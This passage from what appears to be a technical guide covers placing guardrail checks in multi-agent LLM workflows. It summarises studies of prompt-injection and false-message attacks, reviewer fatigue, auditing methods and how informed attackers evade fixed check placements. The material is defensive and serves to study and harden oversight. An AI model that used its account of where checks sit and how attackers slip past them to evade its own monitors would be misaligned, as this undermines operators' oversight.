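Li and colleagues included random placement when they combined MESA's channel ranking with a detector that checks messages against the receiver's other evidence. When the detector flagged a message, the system replaced it with a neutral placeholder and reran the rest of the workflow. They tested two models in five arrangements of the customer-service workflow. They compared each run with a matching one in which the detector withheld nothing, to separate the detector's effect from chance.

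| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | 95% interval | Clean utility | Detector calls | Time per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 14.0% | 0.1–29.4% | 97.4% | 2,925 | 1,169 s |
| 20%, MESA | 32.2% | 21.0–44.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 | 1,637 s |
| 40%, random | 21.6% | 7.4–38.4% | 94.7% | 5,944 | 1,985 s |
| 40%, MESA | 33.1% | 17.7–47.7% | 92.0% | 6,008 | 2,316 s |
| All | 34.0% | 15.6–53.5% | 90.9% | 13,990 | 3,897 s |

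At a 20% budget, MESA's placement prevented 18.2 percentage points more attacks than random placement. Checking the remaining 80% of channels added only 1.8 points. The detector is now the main limit on protection, because about two-thirds of attacks succeed even when it inspects every message. An operator that needs more protection should improve the detector, for example by connecting it to the courier's records, before refining the ranking. The exact size of MESA's advantage is uncertain because the intervals are wide, with only ten combinations of model and arrangement tested.

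MESA's result is also better than its coverage would suggest. In the earlier test, the top 20% of channels were the entry points for 42.9% of successful attacks. To prevent 32.2% of all attacks at those entry points, the detector would have to stop three-quarters of the attacks that entered there, but it stopped only a third of attacks when it ran on every channel. False content that enters on an unguarded channel may later pass through a guarded one, which could explain the difference. The coverage test used three models instead of two, so the figures do not match exactly, but an operator should measure prevention directly instead of inferring it from coverage.

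False alarms do more damage on important channels, where a check might withhold a delivery date rather than a courtesy message. The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages under both MESA and random placement, but clean utility was 4.1 points lower with MESA. MESA's placement also took 40% longer than random placement with nearly the same number of detector calls, perhaps because it led to more repeated work.

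Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a successful attack costs the shop $180, a mishandled honest request costs $20, and a is the share of requests with an attack that would succeed if nothing stopped it. MESA's placement and random placement cost the same when

a × 0.182 × $180 = (1 − a) × 0.041 × $20

This gives an a of about 2.4%. If attacks are rarer than that, the extra harm to honest customers outweighs the extra protection. By the same calculation, checking every channel is better than checking MESA's top 20% only if a is above about 13%, even before counting the extra detector calls.

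Placement can also stop mattering when agents have their own evidence. Itkin put four correctors among 25 agents, six of which held a false belief. When the other agents only copied the majority of their neighbours, the probability that the truth won was 0.75 higher with correctors on the agents with the most links than with correctors placed at random. When every agent could read the full evidence, the difference was zero. This supports Li and colleagues' focus on workflows that divide facts among roles.

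### When the check is a person

Some checks, such as approving an unusually large refund, need a person. The reviewer's attention then limits how many cases they can handle, and sending them more can make their reviews worse.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, ℓ, exceeds a capacity C. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

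r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. An automatic guard scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The guard lets dangerous actions through if the threshold is high, and the reviewer gets tired and approves them if it is low.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when sending everything |
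|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The best shares also should not be applied to an ordinary service, because 83 of the 125 actions needed a person to approve or block them. A shop where 1% of refunds are wrong would need to send a much smaller share to a person.

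Suppose the refund service approves 200 refunds a day and its reviewer has a capacity of 40. If the reviewer sees all 200 and the wrongful ones are spread evenly through the day, the formula gives an average catch rate of 44%. If the reviewer sees only 40 refunds selected by an automatic score, the reviewer catches every wrongful refund among them. Selecting 40 is better if they contain more than 44% of the day's wrongful refunds. Forty chosen at random would contain only 20%, which is worse than sending all 200.

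The order of the reviews also matters, because in this model a harmless case does damage only if it is reviewed before a dangerous one. If refunds can wait until the end of the day, the reviewer can start with the riskiest, and extra cases at the end of the queue cannot weaken the earlier reviews. A service that pays refunds immediately can't sort them first, so it has to limit how many it sends to the reviewer.

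Some evidence suggests that real reviewers become less careful over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

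Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions as each one. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A shop can reduce such differences with a written rule, such as "refuse any refund that the courier's records do not support". It can then add known faulty cases to the queue, with the payment function disconnected, to estimate what share its reviewers catch.

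### Baselines and measures for a test

An operator can compare placements by injecting the same faults into the workflow under each one. A ranking has to be better than simpler choices as well as better than no protection, so the test should include these baselines:

| Baseline | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No checks | The loss and the clean utility without guardrails |
| Every agent or channel | How much the detector can prevent, and at what cost |
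| Random placement | Whether the ranking does better than chance |
| Last agent only | Whether one check at the end is enough |
| Highest graph score | Whether the slower scoring methods are worth running |

For random placement, the operator should average several draws, as Li and colleagues did with five, or average over all possible sets if there are only a few. *BRA-Audit* (2026) describes checking only at the end and checking every interaction as inefficient extremes. A final check has to read a long record and may force the system to undo a lot of work, while constant checks need many model calls. In the refund service, the last-agent baseline should check the payment call, because a check on the final reply would come after the money was sent.

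Placements are comparable only if they add the same overhead. Guarding the supervisor takes four times as many checks as guarding the database agent, so a comparison that allows each placement one agent would be unfair. The operator can instead allow each placement the same number of checks or the same added delay. Anand and Singh do this in their simulations by comparing policies at the same average overhead.

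The operator should report these measures for each placement:

- The harm prevented, in the unit chosen before scoring, such as dollars refunded against policy.
- The share of requests that end both correctly and safely, with and without injected faults. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that blocking unsafe actions individually does not ensure that a task ends safely.
- False alarms per request, and how many of them led to a wrong refusal.
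- The typical added delay and the delay for the slowest 5% of requests, since an average can hide a few long corrections.
- The number of checks, tokens and human reviews.

The operator should choose the placement using one set of faults and report its results on another. Otherwise, a placement that did well on the first set by chance will look better than it is.

### Pick the budget from the curve

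The operator can choose the number of checks by adding them in greedy order and comparing each one's extra benefit with its extra cost. The table continues the refund example, with every check taking the same time. By the earlier estimates, each check costs 2.1 cents per refund if false alarms lead to a correction, and about 41 cents if they block the refund.

| Check added | Extra harm prevented | Net gain if alarms lead to correction | Net gain if alarms block the refund |
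|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment instruction | 105¢ | 103¢ | 64¢ |
| 2. Payment call | 34¢ | 32¢ | −7¢ |
| 3. Policy finding | 16¢ | 14¢ | −25¢ |
| 4. Database report | 12¢ | 10¢ | −29¢ |

If the checks correct the outputs they flag, all four are worth running, so the delay limit determines how many the shop runs. If they block those outputs instead, the shop should run only one check. The right number of agents to guard can therefore depend more on what happens after a false alarm than on the ranking.

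Small gains from adding a check need careful measurement. With 200 injected false dates, the earlier estimate of the saving from one check had a margin of error of about 12 cents per refund, as large as the benefit of the fourth check. Testing the sets with and without the fourth check on the same 200 records narrows the margin to about 6 cents, because only records whose outcomes differ between the two sets affect the comparison.

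The curve from one workflow may not fit another. When tracing failures in Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, Zhang and colleagues found that observing 10% of the stages was as accurate as observing all of them. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, observing more stages improved accuracy. In a third dataset, ignoring the outputs of two particular agents improved accuracy. An operator should therefore test guarding different numbers of agents on its own workflow, including all of them, and choose the smallest number whose net gain is within the margin of error of the best.

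## Move the checks while the workflow runs

A fixed ranking puts the checks in the same places for every request. It can be wrong for a particular run, which may take an unexpected route or pick up an error between two guarded points. An alternative is to decide where to check during the run.

### How a fixed ranking goes out of date during a run

In the refund service, a check on the transaction agent does nothing when the supervisor refuses a refund. Other systems change their routes far more. In *TodyComm* (2026), agents use a separate communication graph for each round of discussion. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes restructuring the team itself during a run, because an agent set up for research may start receiving code to debug.

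Choosing the checks separately for each request solves part of this problem. CAIR's lookup does this, and *JOVE* (2026) selects which subtasks to verify for each query, but both make the selection before the work starts. MAS-Shield's later checks depend on the results of earlier ones, but it always starts with the same critical agents.

An agent's importance can also change from one activation to the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDropout*, trained teams to drop the least useful agents separately in each round. Their average score across six benchmarks was 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than that of an earlier method that kept the same agents throughout. They measured usefulness rather than danger, but the same reasoning applies to the supervisor, which can lose the shop money in only one of its four activations.

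Errors can also build up while nobody checks. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice in the first agent of six frameworks, and in five of them it spread to every agent, even when some agents had reviewing roles. An average of 1.0 rounds already contained the error when they intervened at step 2, compared with 3.9 at step 6. Delay therefore left more to clean up, but these counts don't measure whether agents become harder to persuade. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that in debates, wrong majorities stay wrong more often than they recover.

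But agents correct many errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by single agents using computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%), often within a few steps. They corrected 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. An agent that types into the wrong field can see its mistake on the screen. Time since the last check is a better sign of danger for faults that give no such feedback, such as a false delivery date.

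### How BRA-Audit chooses where to check

*BRA-Audit*, published in August 2026, plans a new set of checks between rounds of a run. It builds a graph in which each node is one output, such as a message, tool result or summary, and each link runs from an earlier output to a later one that depends on it. An agent that acts three times has three nodes. The graph has no loops because links only run forward in time.

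Each output u gets a weight:

w(u) = g(u) × r(u)

The gap g(u) is the number of rounds since the agent that wrote output u was last checked. It includes the coming round, so an agent checked in the last round has a gap of 1. The reach r(u) is the number of outputs that u can affect, including u itself.

The next step is to work out which unchecked material each output inherits. For a set of checks S, the context of output v is v itself plus every earlier output that can reach v by some path without a check on the way. The total unchecked exposure adds up the weights in every context:

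E(S) = Σ Σ w(u)

The outer sum covers every output v, and the inner sum covers every output u in v's context. An output that feeds ten later ones can therefore count eleven times. An output stays in the context if even one path bypasses the checks, so one clean result does not automatically clear everything upstream.

BRA-Audit then works as follows:

1. Multiply the number of candidate outputs by the share to check, and round down to get the budget.
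2. Choose checks by the greedy method, each time taking the candidate that reduces E(S) most, until the budget runs out.
3. In the next round, stop at each chosen output while a language-model auditor reads everything back to the previous check on each branch.
4. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, treat the output as a trusted point for the rest of the round. Otherwise, block it, roll back the affected work, redo it and check again.

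In the final round, the agent that produces the final result always gets a check, which counts towards the budget.

### A chain of four steps

Suppose four agents act in order, each depends only on the one before, and all have an audit gap of 1. The first output can affect all four, so its weight is 4, and the others have weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Step | Weight | Exposure in its context | Exposure removed by a check here |
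|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 0 |

Without checks, the total unchecked exposure is 4 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 30. A check at step 2 stops the first two outputs, which have a combined weight of 7, from reaching the contexts of steps 3 and 4. This cuts the total by 14, more than any other single check would, so BRA-Audit chooses step 2 first. Step 1 has the highest weight, but a check there would not stop step 2's own errors from spreading.

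Total exposure is now 16. A second check would reduce it by 4 at step 1, by 2 at step 3 and by nothing at step 4. A check on the last step never reduces exposure, because no later output inherits from it. Without the compulsory check, the method would leave the final result unguarded.

The audit gap moves the checks from round to round. If nobody has checked the third agent for four rounds, its weight rises from 2 to 8. A check at step 3 would then remove 4 + 3 + 8 = 15, one more than a check at step 2, so the first check moves to step 3.

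### What the tests of BRA-Audit found

The main tests used AgentsNet, a benchmark in which 4, 8 or 16 agents exchange messages to solve problems such as electing a leader. The researchers told about a fifth of the agents to spread false claims and corrupted results. The table compares BRA-Audit with multi-agent debate and with PeerGuard, in which agents inspect one another in every round.

| Condition | Score | Tokens (thousands) |
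|---|---|---|
| No attack, no guard | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no guard | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| Attack, BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| Attack, PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Attack, multi-agent debate | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit brought the score back to its no-attack level. It used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than debate, but twice as many as the clean workflow, which had no attack and no guard. All three defences scored above the clean workflow, debate by 5 points, so some of their benefit probably comes from improving ordinary answers. The table therefore doesn't show exactly how much of the attack each one stopped.

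The researchers varied the budget on 150 hard reasoning questions from the BBH benchmark and on an open-ended task in which agents develop research ideas. Without a guard, attacks reduced the scores to 0.393 on BBH and 0.377 on the open-ended task.

| Share checked | BBH score | BBH tokens (thousands) | Research score | Research tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 6.9 | 0.757 | 33.2 |
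| 40%, random | 0.820 | 8.0 | 0.821 | 37.4 |
| 40%, BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 8.2 | 0.902 | 38.5 |
| 60% | 0.873 | 9.6 | 0.906 | 42.9 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11.3 | 0.897 | 46.8 |

Random placement achieved 91% of BRA-Audit's recovery on BBH and 85% on the research task. As with MAS-Shield, most of the protection came from auditing at all, and choosing where to audit added less. The 4-point gain on BBH is only six questions out of 150. The 8-point gain on the research task is better evidence that placement helps.

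More checks mean less work to redo, but they use more tokens than they save. On BBH, going from 20% to full coverage added about 4,800 tokens of auditing and saved 1,900 tokens of rollback. False alarms also increased with coverage. In runs without an attack, the auditor raised none at 20% coverage. It wrongly flagged 4.7% of BBH runs and 6% of research runs at 40%, and 12% and 16% at full coverage.

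Another test removed the parts of the weight one at a time. On AgentsNet, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.758 without the audit gap (time since the last check) and to 0.793 without reach (the number of outputs affected), so the audit gap mattered more. A simple rotation that checks whichever agent has waited longest might do nearly as well and would be easy to test.

### Whether reach is a good stand-in for harm

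An agent's reach does matter. *HARP* (2026) tested a system with one compromised specialist and no defence. Average harm was 0.22 at that agent and 0.87 across the whole system, because later agents reused its output.

But the number of outputs a fault can reach does not show how much the fault will change them. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) pushed one agent at a time towards or away from a value, such as detachment, and measured the shift in the team's final outputs. The shift was generally larger when the agent could reach more of those outputs. They then tried to predict the shift from the agent's reach, its number of incoming links and how easily the model follows its peers. The prediction explained only 12% of the variation. Its correlation with the measured shift was 0.67 in a mesh but −0.23 in a star, the refund service's arrangement. The study measured expressed values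 rather than harm, so its figures are only a rough guide.

A more basic problem is that BRA-Audit would give the refund service's payment one of the lowest weights in the run, although it is the only output that moves money. In an approved refund, only two of the nine activations follow the payment, so its reach is 3, while the customer-facing agent's first message has a reach of 9.

Suppose each activation depends only on the one before, all audit gaps are 1, and the shop checks 40% of outputs, which rounds down to three checks. The first row of the table shows where BRA-Audit's rule puts them. In the second row, the compulsory check moves from the final reply to the payment call.

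| Compulsory check | Other two checks, in the order chosen |
|---|---|
| Final reply (activation 9) | Supervisor's message to the policy agent (4), supervisor's request for the record (2) |
| Payment call (activation 7) | Database report (3), policy finding (5) |

With the published rule, no check comes between the policy agent's finding and the payment. If that agent misreads the rules, the auditor discovers the mistake only after the payment. Moving the compulsory check produces the same three checks that prevented the most harm within a 3-second limit in the earlier budget example. That match is partly luck, since the rule doesn't account for delivery dates or returns policies. The general lesson is to require a check just before each action that causes harm and use reach to place the others.

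### What a rollback can and cannot undo

Trusted points limit how much work the system has to redo. If a check at step 2 of the four-step chain finds nothing wrong and a check at step 4 finds a fault, the system keeps the first two outputs and repeats only steps 3 and 4. *PropGuard* (2026) instead looks for the contaminated source, which can be a message, a tool result, a memory or the agent itself, then corrects it and replays only the outputs that depend on it. The false delivery date would need this kind of correction.

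A trusted point is only as reliable as the check that created it. If the auditor misses the false date in the database report, later auditors in that round stop reading when they reach that report. The check also resets the database agent's audit gap, so the agent gets a lower weight in the next round even though the fault is still there.

If agents have changed anything besides their messages, a rollback must undo those changes too. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again. This works for files and other things under the system's control.

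A payment is different because its effects are outside the agent. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, few systems can undo such effects, and no internal mechanism can repair an irreversible one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. This works only if the compensating action exists and succeeds. The shop could ask a customer to return $180, but the customer might refuse.

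A rollback can increase the loss. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money, returns to a checkpoint before the transfer and tries again. The model writes a new reference number for the retry, so the bank treats it as a new transaction and pays twice. In the refund service, ordinary code should create the reference number from the order and the returned item, and the payment function should reject any reference number that has already been paid.

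### Limit the worst outcomes across a whole run

BRA-Audit counts dependencies but does not estimate how bad an outcome would be. TAS, the method in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), does estimate this, but it does not count dependencies. It assesses every step an agent takes instead of choosing where to check, and gives the whole run one shared risk budget.

TAS treats the run as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends on the current state and the chosen action. The state consists of the user's request, everything the agent has seen and produced so far, and how much of its risk budget it has used. Risk carries over from one step to the next because earlier outputs affect what the agent does next and earlier risk reduces the remaining budget.

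Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action. It gives each a cost using fixed rules and a language model, and sorts them. It then takes a weighted average of the 11 most expensive, roughly the worst 5%. A plain average over all 200 could hide a rare disaster among many harmless outcomes. If M is the tail average, B the total budget and C the cost so far, TAS allows the step when

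M ≤ B − C

If M exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the action, restores the previous state and asks the agent for another action. After several failed attempts, typically three, it gives a safe fallback response and ends the run. If M equals the remaining budget, TAS allows the step and then stops. The stated aim is to complete as many tasks as possible while keeping tail risk within budget at every step, but TAS filters actions one at a time and does not search for the best sequence.

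Under the published rules, before the language model's adjustment, an ordinary read deducts 0.4 from the shared budget and a high-risk irreversible action deducts at least 13.2. One refund in that class would fit within the recommended budget of 20 at the start of a run, but after 18 harmless reads only 12.8 would remain and TAS would reject it. A shared budget can catch a gradual build-up of risk, but it also penalises long, innocent conversations. A refund that the rules classed as critical would deduct at least 26.4 and never fit, so the shop would have to change the deductions or the budget.

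On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents that use tools, Pan and colleagues averaged results over four models:

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 76.89% | 45.15% |
| Malicious instructions in tool results | 48.60% | 29.73% |
| Hidden triggers in the agent's planning examples | 85.19% | 35.19% |

TAS did not reduce task performance when there was no attack (61.81% without TAS and 63.63% with it). Nearly half of the prompt attacks on the first benchmark still succeeded, but protection was better on AgentDojo, where attack success against GPT-4o fell from 47.51% to 3.93%. TAS took 2.34 times as much computation as no defence, mostly because of the sampling.

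Pan and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 36.68% and a miss rate of 3.93% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. This false-positive rate equals the share of tasks the agent failed to complete. They also report a false-positive rate of 43.26% for the undefended agent, which had no guard to raise an alarm. The false-positive rate therefore includes the agent's own failures and does not measure how often TAS blocks legitimate actions.

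The budget and the focus on bad outcomes seem to reduce attack success the most. For malicious prompts, average attack success rose from 45.15% to 85.5% without the budget, and to 78.9% when a plain average replaced the tail measure. Removing the extra weight on the worst samples raised it to 62.5%. This increase is hard to explain, because the largest weight under the published formula is only about 5% higher than the smallest.

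### When to move the checks

| | Fixed ranking | BRA-Audit | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it decides | Before the service starts | Between rounds | Before every step |
| What it uses | Estimates or tests of each agent | The last round's graph and the record of checks | The run so far and a cost for each sampled outcome |
| What it checks | The same agents or channels every time | A chosen share of outputs | Every step |
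| Main weakness | Cannot react to an unusual run | Ignores how harmful each output is | Depends on the cost scores and needs many samples |

These methods address different problems, and neither paper's main comparisons include a fixed ranking. BRA-Audit's placement test compared it with random selection, while Pan and colleagues compared TAS mostly with prompt-based defences and with guards that judge each step separately. An operator considering either method should test it against the best fixed placement that adds the same delay.

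A fixed ranking probably suits the refund service. Its runs are short, their possible routes are known, and one function sends the money. BRA-Audit also needs a graph from an earlier round, which a single refund request doesn't have, so the shop would have to use the graph from a previous request. Moving the checks makes more sense for a research or software team whose agents act repeatedly over many rounds, where nobody can predict which output will matter.

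An operator can combine the two approaches by keeping fixed checks on irreversible actions and moving the rest. With four checks per round, for example, a software team could always guard deployment and file deletion and use the other two on the influential agents that have gone longest without a check.

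## Protect the ranking from attackers and keep it current

A ranking determines which messages go unchecked, so it can help an attacker as well as the operator. It also goes out of date when developers change models, prompts or tools.

### Fixed placement fails against an informed attacker

Li and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by knowing where the checks are. They ran the customer-service workflow with two models in the chain, ring and hub arrangements. The defender guarded two channels and the attacker corrupted three. They compared an attacker who knew only MESA's ranking of the channels with one who also knew how the defender placed the checks, including the exact channels if the placement was fixed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

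| Placement of the two checks | Attacker knows the ranking | Attacker also knows the placement policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on the top two channels | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Random, from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Random, from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Random, from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Top channel, plus one from the top three | 12.8% | 59.4% |
| Top channel, plus one from the top four | 10.0% | 55.3% |

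Fixed placement gave the best protection against the attacker who knew only the ranking, and nearly the worst against the one who knew the placement. In the worst case, 97% of attacks by the attacker who knew the placement succeeded. The 9.2% figure also may not hold, because anyone who knows the ranking and the number of checks can work out a fixed placement.

Drawing two channels at random from the top four does 3.6 percentage points worse against the less informed attacker but 10.5 points better against the more informed one. On these figures, the random draw is better if more than about a quarter of attackers know the placement policy.

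Even with that policy, nearly half of informed attacks succeeded, and more would probably succeed against a real guardrail. The detector that Li and colleagues tested elsewhere prevented only 34% of attacks, even when it ran on every channel. In this test, the attack success rate was 9.2% with two guarded channels, which suggests the test assumed that guardrails stop every attack they inspect.

The advantage of drawing from the top four channels is uncertain too. Drawing from all channels did only 7 points worse, and each figure averages six combinations of model and arrangement, with three random draws for each random policy. The two policies are identical in the chain, which has only four channels.

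The arrangement of agents affected the attack success rate more than the placement policy did. With fixed placement and a fully informed attacker, only about 14% of attacks succeeded in the hybrid arrangement and 7% in the mesh, where agents had more routes to correct information. Giving the supervisor a second source for delivery dates may therefore protect the shop better than hiding its checks.

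### Set the odds by the size of the loss

Network defenders face a similar problem when placing honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal intruders. Defenders can deploy only a few, and intruders adapt to where the honeypots are. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to model placement as a game between a defender and an attacker.

In an illustrative game, a false payment instruction costs the shop $180 and a false policy finding costs $90. The shop can check only one of the two each time, and the check never fails. The attacker knows how often each is checked but not which one will be checked next. If the shop always checks the payment instruction, the attacker can still cost it $90 through the policy finding. Checking each half the time is no better, because half of the false payment instructions get through, for an average loss of $90.

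The best odds make both losses equal. If q is the chance of guarding the payment instruction, then

(1 − q) × $180 = q × $90

This makes q two-thirds and the average loss $60 on either channel. Randomising helps only when the odds reflect the losses, which may be why drawing from all channels equally helped so little in the MESA test.

The shop should draw new guardrail placements for each run, as Li and colleagues did, because an attacker has more time to discover a placement that stays the same for a week. It should leave the payment call out of the draw and keep the fixed check on that call. This exception is an inference, because the MESA test covered only channels between agents.

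### Keep the ranking private and put cheap checks everywhere

Li and colleagues advise operators to treat the ranking as security-sensitive. In workflows with no guardrails, attackers who corrupted two channels succeeded 48% of the time when they knew the ranking and 35% when they chose the channels at random. Sensible precautions include storing the ranking with other security settings, keeping it out of the agents' prompts, and giving customers the same refusal whichever check fired, though nobody has measured how much these help. Someone who knows the workflow well could also produce a similar ranking, so secrecy should not be the only defence.

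A lightweight check on every agent limits what an attacker can do through agents without guardrails. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) attacked a LangGraph workflow with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. Fixed authorisation rules contained compromised agents even when the models upstream failed to detect the attack. Adding a monitoring layer cut false alarms about hijacked agents from 49% to 7%.

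MAS-Guard's coded rules did much less, probably because most of the attacks in those tests stayed within the rules. In the refund service, a rule that caps each refund at the order price would stop an $1,800 payment for $180 headphones, but not a refund based on a false delivery date, because the transaction agent is authorized to pay it.

### Restrict the ranking to channels that outsiders can reach

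MESA scores the damage a false message would do, even if no attacker could plant one. An operator can account for this by tagging each channel with the access an attacker would need. Li and colleagues use four tiers, based on which agent sends the message.

| Tier | Sending agent | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Customer-facing | The ability to send a message to the service |
| Easily influenced tool | Database | Write access to records that users control |
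| Curated tool | Policy | Write access to the curated knowledge base |
| Internal | Supervisor, transaction | Control of an internal agent or of messages in transit |

The least accessible tier is often the most damaging, as the 70% success rate on internal channels in the ring showed.

The tags should depend on who can write the content, not on the type of input. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers generally treat the user's prompt as trusted and tool results as untrusted. That may suit a personal assistant, but a public refund service shouldn't assume its user prompts are trustworthy, because anyone can write them.

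The operator restricts the ranking by removing the channels that outsiders cannot reach and keeping the rest in order. In the earlier illustrative ranking, the payment instruction came first, the customer's request second and the database report third. The payment instruction comes from the supervisor, so the operator removes it and places the two checks on the customer's request and the database report.

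In Li and colleagues' tests, guarding the highest-ranked reachable channel reduced attack success from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub and from 5% to 3% in the chain. These gains were modest partly because there was little damage to prevent.

Removing internal channels completely assumes that nobody will ever reach them. A safer but untested method is to multiply each channel's attack success rate by the share of attackers who could reach it. For example, a channel with 70% success that 1% of attackers can reach scores 0.7%, while one with 10% success that half of them can reach scores 5%. The restriction applies only to attacks. The supervisor can also misjudge a case when there is no attack, so the operator should rank ordinary mistakes separately.

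### How a ranking goes out of date

A ranking can be wrong because something has changed or because the original tests missed a case. Operators can look for signs of each problem.

| Problem | Signs |
|---|---|
| The representative queries leave out a function | Requests unlike any stored query, or an agent that runs but has no score |
| A model, prompt or tool has changed | A new version in the logs, or different outcomes on a fixed set of test requests |
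| An agent creates other agents during a run | Agents or channels in the logs that are missing from the graph |
| A request matches the wrong stored query | Agents run in a different order from the stored run, even though the texts are similar |

Changes to a hosted model are the hardest to notice because the operator does not make them. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers do not always announce updates, and they retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect in GPT-4o that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same protocol and named model version. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but a fault in the test could also produce an exact zero every time.

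*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. This is weaker evidence of a silent change, because a language model can give different answers to the same request by chance.

An announced upgrade can also cause new faults. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open-weight models. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would become wrong. The operator therefore has to rerun its tests after an upgrade, even if the new model is better on average.

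*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring change by the share of test requests whose outcome differs between two versions. For the refund service, the outcomes could be paying, refusing and sending the case to a person. Suppose 12 of 200 outcomes change after an update, a drift of 6%. If two runs of the old version already differ on 8 requests, most of that drift is probably chance. The measure also misses a payment of $1,800 instead of $180 because both count as paying, so the shop should compare the amounts too.

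The test set should include planted faults as well as honest requests. A new model could handle every honest request correctly and still be more likely than the old one to accept a false delivery date, which would change the ranking without changing the outcomes of those requests.

Many model changes will make little difference. When Lu and colleagues replaced one agent's model at a time, task success changed by a median of only about one percentage point, but replacing the Coder's model lowered it in every arrangement. Scores also vary between identical tests, as they did when Lu and colleagues repeated their removal runs, so an operator should measure this variation on its own workflow before concluding that the ranking has changed.

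Agents created during a run are a problem for any method that scores agents in advance. Li and colleagues say that MESA needs channels that persist from one run to the next, and suggest scoring reusable templates for temporary channels. The operator also needs to be able to tell temporary agents apart to find them in the logs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a persistent identity for every agent instance, including sub-agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues also warn that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that created them has stopped, and recommend time limits and automatic shutdown.

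### An upkeep routine

The following routine comes from reasoning and published recommendations, not from experiments on guardrail rankings.

1. Run a fixed set of honest and faulty requests every week, and add some new ones each time. *RADE* also recommends combining a persistent set with a fresh one, since a fixed set cannot show how the service handles new kinds of request.
2. Rescore after any change to a model, prompt, tool or channel, or when the weekly outcomes change by more than chance would explain. A new function needs only its own representative query, but a changed agent affects every stored query in which it runs. With CAIR, a careful analysis of one refund query takes about 21 minutes.
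3. Check every agent until the new scores are ready. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which suspends an agent after a model update until it passes validation again. That may suit an agent that can cause severe harm, but it would stop the shop from paying refunds.
4. Treat a newly created agent as high-ranking until tests show otherwise. If it comes from a template that the operator has already scored, it can take the template's score.
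5. Check a random sample of outputs from low-ranked agents, and use full checking for unfamiliar requests.

### When to fall back to full checking

Giloni and colleagues do not say how to handle requests unlike any stored query. The minimum similarity threshold suggested earlier would send such requests to full checking, but evidence from semantic caches suggests this threshold will not be enough. These caches avoid a model call by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one.

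*TweakLLM* (2025) tested such matching on pairs of questions from the website Quora. With a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of matches were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.97 cut errors to 3% with one matching model, but the cache then found only about a fifth of the valid matches. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why no threshold solves the problem. An added condition can change the right answer while barely changing the similarity score, so a wrong match can score higher than a right one.

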